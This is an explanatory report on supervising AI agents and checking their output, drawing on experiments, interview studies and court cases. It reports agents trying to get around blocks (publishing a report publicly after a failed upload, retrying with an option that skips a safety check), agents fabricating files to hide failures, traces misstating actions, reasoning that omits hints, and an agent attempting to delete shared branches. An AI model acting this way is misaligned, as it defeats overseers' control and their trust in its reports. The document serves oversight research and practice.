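The main experiment ran the baseline and constrained versions 100 times each across four datasets. Three experts, who did not know which version had produced a study, judged whether the available data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results. They found critical failures in 72% of baseline runs and 16% of constrained runs. Fabricated references and similar inventions were the main failure in 21 baseline runs and 3 constrained runs. The baseline did worst on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which the model had probably seen least about in training. It failed in 88% of runs on these registers, compared with 16% for the constrained version.

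The other 80 runs tested the safeguards separately, on two of the datasets. This table shows how many runs failed:

| | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Adding human approval cut failures by 25 percentage points where the AI wrote the code, and by 15 points where fixed scripts were already in place. Adding fixed scripts cut them by 35 points without human approval and by 25 points with it, so the scripts seem to have helped somewhat more than approval did. But the 15-point difference is only three runs and could easily be chance. Chance could also explain the combined result for approval, which was 13 failures in 40 runs with it and 21 in 40 without. The evidence for the scripts is stronger, with 11 failures in 40 runs with them and 23 in 40 without. It is less clear how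 the scripts helped, since data-processing errors were the main failure in only one run of each version in the main experiment.

Zhu and colleagues also count failures in a way that favours human approval. They counted a run as a success if a person refused to publish a flawed study, because the safeguard had contained the flaw. In one such run, the AI set out to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so a later difference could not be attributed to the scheme. The AI played this down in its early drafts, and the person in charge declined to approve the study.

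Stopping that study was useful, but it did not produce a sound study. In the main experiment, 35% of constrained runs lacked a credible causal argument, although only 16% counted as failures. At most 65% of the constrained runs can therefore have produced sound work, compared with 28% of the baseline runs. That is still a large improvement, though smaller than the fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16% suggests.

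The experiment didn't measure how long people spent on each decision or whether others would have decided differently. The constrained version also had extra AI agents to support the approvals, which may account for some of the benefit. Approval helps only if refusing it stops the work. Jarmak distinguishes a review that can block the next step from one that records an objection while the work continues.

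### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can now leave almost all proof checking to computers. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

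No one could have read the proof's 17 million lines in a day, so several independent programs checked it. Human experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two other programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The formal statement needs care because Lean's kernel can't check whether it is the one people meant. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a statement.

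Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists several ways this can happen when software translates mathematics into Lean, including added conditions and weakened conclusions. Xena also examined 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

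The legal team's quotation-matching program has the same limitation on a much smaller scale. It can show that all 13 quotations appear in the contract, but not that those items are the ones a manager needs.

AI can help compare a formal statement with the original, but *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean, leaves the final decision to a human expert because AI reviewers can share the translator's mistakes. The expert's task is manageable if the statement is short. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything a person must check into 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

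## Supervising an AI agent while it works

An agent writing a legal team's weekly memo may take dozens of steps, such as searching the contract folder, reading amendments and looking up the law, before a lawyer sees a draft. A lawyer who checks its work along the way can catch an early mistake, such as relying on an outdated clause, before later steps build on it. To do this, the lawyer must be able to see the mistake and have some way to correct it.

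### What a supervisor can watch and do

Most agents show a trace, which is a record of their plan, reasoning and actions. Suppose the memo is about whether the company can leave a contract early. During the run, a lawyer could watch six things:

- Plan: does it cover every way out of the contract, or only termination for the supplier's breach?
- Sources opened: has the agent read the second amendment, or only the original contract?
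- Actions: is it only reading and drafting, or also sending emails and changing shared files?
- Assumptions: has it guessed that English law applies because the supplier has a London address?
- Spending: has a run that usually costs $6 reached $30, which may mean that the agent is going in circles?
- Deviations: has it skipped a step in the plan, such as checking the notice period?

Assumptions are probably the hardest to see, because an agent can make one without listing it. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before they start work. One described a plan that could never have worked because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Felder and colleagues then built a system in which the agent lists its assumptions and labels the support for each: evidence in the code, a claim from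 a named source, a test to come later, or nothing. The agent also lists the sources it could not reach. A lawyer could ask for the same lists at the top of a memo plan.

An agent may not follow even a good plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which coding agents often departed from the plans they were given. Bad plans also led to worse results than no plan.

A supervisor who spots a problem can edit the plan, refuse an action, pause the run, take over or undo what the agent has done. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent operates a web browser, the user can change the plan before the run, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse actions that the agent can't reverse.

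Undoing an agent's action often takes less effort than approving it in advance. If the agent rewrites a paragraph badly, a lawyer can restore the previous version, so there is little reason to approve every edit. An email to a supplier usually can't be undone once it is sent, so there is more reason to approve it first.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding agents give people too few chances to redirect them. They say an agent should pause when it faces a real choice between paths or is about to commit to one, instead of presenting finished work to accept or reject. They propose measuring how steerable an agent is by giving it an instruction at such a point and comparing what it does next with what the person wanted. An agent that pauses often but ignores the answers would score badly.

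### Hold points and permits to work

A hold point is a step at which work must stop until a named person approves it. Builders use hold points for work that later steps will cover up. For example, an inspector has to approve the placement of steel bars before a contractor pours concrete over them, because nobody can easily check it afterward.

A permit to work is written permission to do one hazardous job, such as welding inside a fuel tank. It names the job, the place, the precautions, the people and the hours, and it expires. A permit for an AI agent that emails suppliers might allow messages to three named suppliers, with attachments from one folder, until 5 p.m. on Friday. The software should enforce these limits.

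Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI company's coding agent, gives examples of what happens when permission is vague. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both users had approved a goal without specifying what the agent could delete or cancel.

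In the weekly memo, hold points belong at steps that the team can't reverse and at steps on which much of the later work depends:

| Step | Hold point? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the question, the governing law and the sources | Yes | Everything later depends on them |
| Search and read the files | No | Reading changes nothing |
| List the clauses that apply and the assumptions made | Yes | The analysis depends on them |
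| Email the supplier for a missing document | Yes | Nobody can recall the email |
| Write the analysis and the draft | No | The lawyer can discard it |
| Send the memo to the manager who asked for it | Yes | The manager may act on it |

Approving the list of clauses might take a lawyer ten minutes, which costs about $17. Suppose one memo in ten relies on the wrong clause, and the lawyer catches 80% of these mistakes at the hold point. Each catch saves the full day, worth $800, that a lawyer would otherwise waste checking the draft. The hold point then saves an average of $64 per memo. A similar stop after every search would cost more than it saved, because a bad search wastes only a minute or two. Each hold point also needs a deputy, or the memo will wait whenever the named person is in court.

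### Three studies of people checking an agent

Watching an agent helps only if people notice what is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of this at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants. All of them worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI and could intervene as they liked. Leaving out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and agent together got these results:

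| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the appetizer section. In six of the aquarium runs, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

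Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two wrong and one right.

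| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps while hiding how well the agent had carried them out. But each display came with different tasks, so the specification display may have had easier ones. The percentages also rest on only 23 verdicts on wrong answers per display.

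For the third study, the researchers added the specification display to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

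When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85).

The new interface made participants faster and more confident, but it did not help them catch more wrong answers. Counts calculated from the published averages show that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

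Samples this small can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or which design is best. People used to working with agents gave ten wrong aquarium answers out of twelve, which is hard to dismiss as bad luck. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy effect runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. The interval for faster error-finding includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence begins at about zero. Reliably detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 54% to 64% would take roughly 375 wrong answers per interface, even if every verdict were independent, and this study had 24.

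The design limits the findings too. The researchers made the annotations by hand, and the last two studies tested people returning to finished work rather than watching the agent live. The final study used GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed. A better model would produce fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones would not obviously be easier to spot.

### Why a trace can mislead

A trace usually combines the software's log, which can include the files the agent opened and the commands it ran, with the model's own account of its reasons and actions. The model's account can be wrong. In the pizza task, a participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

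An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its answer, because only part of the calculation behind the answer appears in the text. Writing out intermediate steps can help the agent reach an answer, but the steps don't have to include everything that influenced it.

Researchers can test for omissions in a model's explanation by changing something that shouldn't affect its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but a fluent explanation may still be incomplete.

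In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or using other sources in place of ones they could not reach. They suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

Anthropic designed an automatic check on Claude Code's actions. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something dangerous. Anthropic found that the checker did worse on a test of overstepping when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions. But the test had only 52 real cases, and Anthropic removed both kinds of text at once, so it's impossible to tell which one made the checker worse.

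The trace is still useful for finding mistakes. If the agent writes that it is assuming English law, the lawyer can check that assumption at once. If it writes that it will ignore an amendment, the lawyer has a good reason to stop the run. The trace can also reveal a bad intention before any of the agent's actions look suspicious. But the lawyer learns much less from a trace that shows no problem, and should still check the list of files the agent opened.

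A team can also use the researchers' method. Suppose the folder contains an email in which a director writes, "I'm sure we can get out of this." The lawyer can run the analysis again without the email. If the conclusion changes, the email may have influenced it, whatever reasons the memo gives. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a few runs with the email and a few without it would be more convincing than one of each.

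### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one routine request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Felder and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Earlier in 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

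A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

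These are bad results, though real users may be more careful, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would not destroy anything of their own. Testers who saw 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw fewer. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to let a model make most of these approvals, and that model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

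The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they were still reading them. The figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, including matters of taste. For the legal team, four approvals at important steps are likely to get more attention than sixty small ones.

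But reviewing plans can become routine too. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could reverse it.

### Deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost attention and skill to people who supervise AI agents. One of their remedies is what they call strategic friction, which makes the supervisor think before the work can go on. It can take several forms:

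- Committing first: the lawyer writes down whether the company can leave the contract before seeing the agent's view.
- Choosing when to look: the lawyer decides whether to see the agent's answer at all, and can work unaided.
- Answering a question: before approving the clauses, the lawyer has to write what evidence would change the decision.
- Gating an action: the agent can't email the supplier until someone has checked the message, and it may have to offer alternatives instead of a single draft.

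Other proposals reduce the number of decisions or protect the supervisor's judgement. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, while software checks anything that doesn't need judgement. Supervisors could take breaks, rotate between tasks, and sometimes do the work without AI. Managers could plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them. The person approving a memo should not be the one who needs it finished by a deadline, since that person has a reason to let mistakes through.

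Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they did not test this package, and a few of the ideas are new. Some of the monitoring they suggest, such as tracking how long a person takes to approve each action, could become surveillance or a target that people learn to game.

One objection to friction is that it takes up time the agent was supposed to save. Felder and colleagues found some evidence for this. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the built-in planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, a rival agent. They reported more control with Waypoint but spent longer reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance on AI.

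The objection is right about adding friction at every step. A two-minute question at each of the memo's sixty steps would take two hours, and after the first ten the lawyer would probably be pasting in the same answer. Asking only at four hold points would take eight minutes, which seems reasonable for steps where a mistake could waste a day or reach a supplier. Felder and colleagues similarly let reviewers reject any assumption without requiring them to confirm each one, because a long series of confirmations might encourage the rubber-stamping that the review was meant to prevent.

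### Stopping the work

Anyone on the legal team should be able to pause an agent, but only the lawyer responsible for the memo, or a deputy, should restart it. An unnecessary pause usually delays the work by a few minutes, while restarting too soon could let the agent repeat the harm.

The team can set some stopping rules in advance, so that stopping the agent doesn't always depend on someone watching. Claude Code's automatic mode returns control to the user after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run. The legal team might add a spending limit and an immediate stop if the agent tries to open a folder it isn't allowed to access.

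Agents also need a rule for what to do when they are blocked. In two cases, an agent that was still trying to finish its task tried to get around the block. In the first, inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. In the second, a safety check rejected an agent's command, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

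Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, would require Microsoft's own models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It would also forbid them to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication and intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027, so the code is not yet evidence of how any model behaves.

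The rule also leaves unclear what counts as a workaround. Anthropic lets a blocked agent look for a safer route, partly because its checker sometimes blocks harmless actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions, this happened about once in every 250 actions. If every such block ended the run, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily. A permit helps to define which alternatives are allowed. If a legal database is down, the agent may use another one that the permit already lists, but it may not log in with a colleague's password.

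Stopping an agent can leave work half done. Suppose the lawyer pauses the email agent after it has written to seven of twelve suppliers. Without a record of those seven, whoever restarts it may send them a second request or forget the other five. The record should list what the agent has finished, what it has changed but not finished, and what it was about to do. The team should also suspend the agent's access to email and shared files until someone has read the record.

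Industry has learned the importance of such records from disasters. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The official inquiry concluded that the night shift started the pump without knowing this, and the gas that escaped caused the first explosion. The disaster killed 167 people. The platform had a permit system, but the information about the valve did not reach the night shift.

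For the memo, the safest place to restart is usually the last hold point before the mistake, because a person has approved the work up to there. If the agent used the wrong amendment, the lawyer can correct the list of clauses and have the agent redo the analysis. Asking it to fix only the final paragraph could leave the same mistake elsewhere in the draft.

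## Checking a finished draft

Once the agent has delivered the weekly memo, a lawyer has to decide whether the company can rely on it. Reading it once from beginning to end is a poor method, because a fluent draft is easy to agree with. The lawyer will probably catch more by going through it several times, looking for a different kind of error each time:

1. Compare the draft with the acceptance criteria.
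2. Open every source that carries weight, and confirm that it exists and supports the claim.
3. Recompute the figures from the original data.
4. Test each inference for a missing premise or a counterexample.
5. Look for omissions, using an outline made without the AI.
6. Judge the tone and whether the memo suits its reader.

The lawyer first compares the draft with the criteria because this is quick and can end the review. If the memo answers the wrong question, she doesn't need to check its footnotes. She checks sources before figures and inferences because both depend on them. By the time she looks for omissions, she has read the main sources and knows what the draft could have used. She checks tone last to avoid polishing paragraphs she may delete. Good style can also hide a wrong answer. Consultants who used GPT-4, for example, produced work that was more coherent but less often right.

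The lawyer won't use the outline until the fifth pass, but she should write it before opening the draft. After reading ten pages, she would find it hard to think of a heading that the AI hadn't. She should also write it on her own. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment in which people caught 36.7% of an AI's errors when working alone and 20.6% when working with an AI assistant.

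### A ten-page memo with 40 claims

Suppose the memo covers whether the company can end a warehouse software contract 18 months early, and what that would cost. The lawyer marks 40 claims that she can check. Of these, 26 rely on a source, 6 are figures and 8 are inferences.

A lawyer checking an AI draft has to sort its statements by kind because each kind needs a different test. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that reviewers of AI text must first work out whether a passage is, for example, a fact, an inference or a calculation. One sentence can contain two kinds. "The supplier missed three service targets, so we can leave without paying" contains a fact and an inference, and the lawyer can look up only the fact.

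She then ranks the claims by how much an error would matter. *Controlling Context*, a 2025 interview study of chip design and other high-precision work, asked people which part of an AI's output would be the worst to get wrong. The lawyer can ask the same about the memo, where 14 claims would change the advice if they were wrong, 12 would change an amount or a date, and 14 are background, such as the year the supplier was founded.

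Of the 26 claims that rest on a source, 8 could change the advice, and she gives them fifteen minutes each. Another 8 could change a detail and get five minutes each. The other 10 are background and get two minutes each, enough to confirm that the source exists and contains the fact. Dividing the total of three hours equally would give each claim about seven minutes, which is too little to read a clause with its definitions and amendments and far more than she needs to check the supplier's founding date.

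Checking the most important claims first saves more money. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong and a lawyer catches 70% of the errors she checks for. If an error in an important claim costs $20,000, checking that claim saves $280 on average, while fifteen minutes of her time costs $25. If an error in a background claim costs $200, checking it saves $2.80 on average, which pays for less than two minutes of her time.

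The full check takes the lawyer a day. The table includes one error of each type, though few drafts would have all six.

| Pass | Minutes | Error in the draft | How the lawyer finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the outline | 30 | – | – |
| Criteria | 20 | Gives no last date for notice | The criteria require one |
| Sources | 180 | Cites a case to show that notice by email is valid | The contract in that case allowed email, and this one doesn't |
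| Figures | 60 | Puts the exit fee at $54,000 | The latest invoice has a higher monthly price |
| Inferences | 80 | Concludes that missed targets let the company leave free | The company has already accepted refunds for them |
| Omissions | 40 | Leaves out how the company gets its data back | The outline has a heading for it |
| Tone and fit | 20 | Tells the manager the company can "safely" leave | The lawyer thinks the supplier might win a dispute |
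| Correct and recheck | 50 | – | – |

The email case is real and the draft quotes it correctly, so a program that checks quotations against their sources would not flag the citation. The lawyer finds the error only by reading enough of the judgment to see what kind of contract the judge was discussing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The draft's citation might satisfy that rule and still mislead the manager.

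The exit fee is a quarter of the remaining monthly payments. The draft multiplies 18 months by $12,000 and takes 25%, which correctly gives $54,000. If the lawyer only repeated the calculation, she would approve the figure. But the monthly payment rose to $12,600 in January, so the fee is $56,700. She has to check the invoices to find the error, because the draft's numbers are consistent with one another.

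The inference about missed targets also starts from true statements. One clause lets a customer leave without a fee after three missed targets, and the supplier missed three. To test the inference, the lawyer asks whether a customer could still have to pay when both facts are true. A customer might have given up the right to leave without a fee, for example by settling the complaint. She searches the contract for other ways to lose that right and finds a clause that makes a refund the full remedy for a missed target. The inference therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the company had accepted no refunds.

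The draft doesn't show that a section on data is missing. The contract lets the supplier delete a customer's files 30 days after the contract ends, and the lawyer looks for such a clause only because her outline includes "getting our data back". After using her own outline, she can ask an AI for more ideas. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, suggests running the same literature search through two tools and comparing the results. It also suggests asking an AI in a fresh session what a proposed framing leaves out. The lawyer would still have to check its suggestions.

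### How people check in practice

Few people seem to check as methodically as this. The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. The study's definition of critical thinking included checking, but also things like rewording a prompt, so the share of outputs that people checked may be lower.

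Workers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task was associated with half the odds of thinking critically about it. For an average task, that would mean a drop in the probability of critical thinking from 59% to about 42%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task unaided was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output with about 36% higher odds.

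The survey can't show that confidence caused people to think less. Checking less is also reasonable when a tool deserves confidence, and Lee and colleagues did not measure whether these tools did. Still, the result suggests a risk for the legal team, because after the agent writes ten good memos in a row, the lawyer will be more confident in it and may give the eleventh less attention, even if that memo is about an unfamiliar kind of contract.

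In their written answers about how they checked, 125 of the 319 workers mentioned clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned examining the sources the AI had cited, which is the check that exposes an invented reference. More may have done so without mentioning it, and many tasks would have had no citations.

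Lack of time was a barrier for 44 people, and 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they did not know the subject well enough. A few thought checking was someone else's job. One worker who wrote marketing material with ChatGPT left verification to another part of the team. This works only if that part of the team knows it is responsible for checking.

AI seems to save less effort on evaluation than on other kinds of thinking. Workers reported that evaluation took less effort with AI in 55% of the relevant tasks, compared with 69% to 79% for activities such as recalling facts or organising ideas. In 16% of tasks, evaluation took more effort with AI than without it.

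Other surveys differ on how often people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. But Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Their survey covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Both figures can be right, since someone who usually checks may sometimes skip it.

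In the American survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait until something looks suspicious will miss errors that are hard to spot. For example, an exit fee of $54,000 looks no more suspicious than one of $56,700, so a reader might not notice if the wrong one appeared in a draft.

Frequent checking can go together with good judgement but doesn't guarantee it. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), people who scored higher on a critical thinking questionnaire checked more often and in more ways, and were more accurate when they checked facts. But the university students in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) strongly endorsed checking while reporting less growth in their ability to tell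 whether an answer was right.

The difficulty of the problem also affects checking. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study of about 22 people, found that 86% felt able to verify an answer to a simple problem and 59% an answer to a complex one. The difference is only about six people, and they were rating themselves, but it fits the barriers that Lee and colleagues found. A trainee could confirm that the memo's sources exist and recompute its exit fee, but would need to know something about contracts to consider that a customer might have given up its right to leave.

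### When to stop

Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that checking has no obvious end. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation, she writes that people generally know when something they are creating is done, or at least good enough. But someone checking a draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take. If they find one, they have to correct it and check again, and if they don't, the effort can feel wasted.

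Knowing when to stop checking a draft is harder than knowing when to stop writing one, though plenty of writers can't stop revising. A writer can see that a section is missing, but a reviewer who finds no errors can't tell whether there are none or she missed them. A lawyer who stops checking when she feels satisfied may stop too early on a well-written memo and too late on a clumsy one.

She can decide in advance what will count as finished. For this memo, she approves the draft when:

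- every acceptance criterion and every heading in her outline has an answer;
- each of the 40 claims has had the check that its rank calls for;
- she has corrected every error that affects the advice, an amount or a date, and has rechecked whatever depended on it without finding another.

Most claims don't depend on one another, so after a correction the lawyer only has to recheck the claims it affects. Correcting the monthly price changes the exit fee, the total cost of leaving and the saving in the opening paragraph. It doesn't change the notice period, so she has no reason to reread that clause. Ticking off the 40 claims also shows her how far she has got, even when she finds nothing wrong.

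The lawyer also needs a rule for giving up on a draft, and a reasonable one is to reject it if two of the 14 claims that could change the advice turn out to be wrong. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, two or more would be wrong in only about 3% of memos. Two errors suggest this draft is worse than usual and she has probably missed others. The draft in the table would fail during the fourth pass, after the email case and the refunds. She would then send the agent back to the last hold point before the mistakes, or write the memo herself.

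Finally, the review needs a time limit. Writing the memo by hand takes two days, so each hour of checking beyond the first day reduces the time the AI saved, and a two-day check saves no time. But running out of time is no reason to approve the memo. If the lawyer has six claims left at the end of the day, she can ask for more time, tell the manager which claims nobody has checked, or take those claims out, but only if the advice doesn't depend on them.

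### Failures that got through

Courts provide the best-documented examples of unchecked AI work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented material. It had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and more than 2,000 by mid-November 2026 (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves, so the total is a poor guide to how lawyers behave.

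In August 2026, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. With that many, opening even a handful of the sources would probably have exposed the problem.

*Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that a Cleveland attorney filed a brief that cited four nonexistent cases, included quotations that were missing from the opinions she cited, and misrepresented seven real cases. A search for each case name would have caught only the nonexistent cases, so someone had to read the opinions to find the other errors.

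When the court asked for the four cases, the attorney sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026, but it also considered her neglect of other clients, so the suspension does not show how severely courts punish fake citations alone.

*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Matthew Lee, 2026) describes a foreign lawyer who failed to recheck his submissions and correspondence, which contained non-existent cases and unsupported statements of law. He used AI again after the first errors were discovered. A disciplinary tribunal struck him off. He also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal made clear that it would have struck him off for the AI errors alone.

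Checking citations would not have prevented every failure, because sometimes the fault was in the task itself. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Comparing the work with even a basic standard for witness statements would have exposed the fault.

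The Deloitte Australia report, for which the government paid A$440,000, shows the same weakness outside the courts. Some of the papers it cited did not exist, so nobody can have opened them all, whatever other checks the firm carried out. Lockey and Gillespie note that Deloitte formally apologised.

Academic reviewers also miss invented references. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers' main job is to judge whether the research is sound and new, and they may assume that the authors have checked their own references.

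### Why these cases give no error rate

Counts of known failures depend on who compiles them and what they include. Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his tracker reached 100 British cases in October 2026. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 for 2026. The totals are compatible because the Bureau searched one year's published judgments from England and Wales, while Lee's tracker covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

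Even a complete list of detected failures would not show how often AI-assisted work is wrong. In Naito's formulation, institutions see only V × p × d errors, where V is the number of outputs, p is the probability that an output contains an error, and d is the probability that someone detects the error.

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs. If 5% contain an invented case and courts notice 40% of those, 200 failures are known and 300 are unknown. If 20% contain an invented case and courts notice 10%, 200 failures are still known, but 1,800 are unknown. The growing number of entries in Charlotin's database could likewise reflect more use of AI, more careless use or more alert judges.

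The known court cases are also unlikely to be typical of AI's errors. An opponent can show with a quick search that a cited case doesn't exist, while a missing section on data may never be noticed. The court cases are good evidence that people skip the source check, but weak evidence about missed inferences and omissions, which may be more common.

The peer-review estimate is closer to a rate because it is a share of all accepted papers at two conferences. But it covers only references, and it leaves out papers with only one invented reference.

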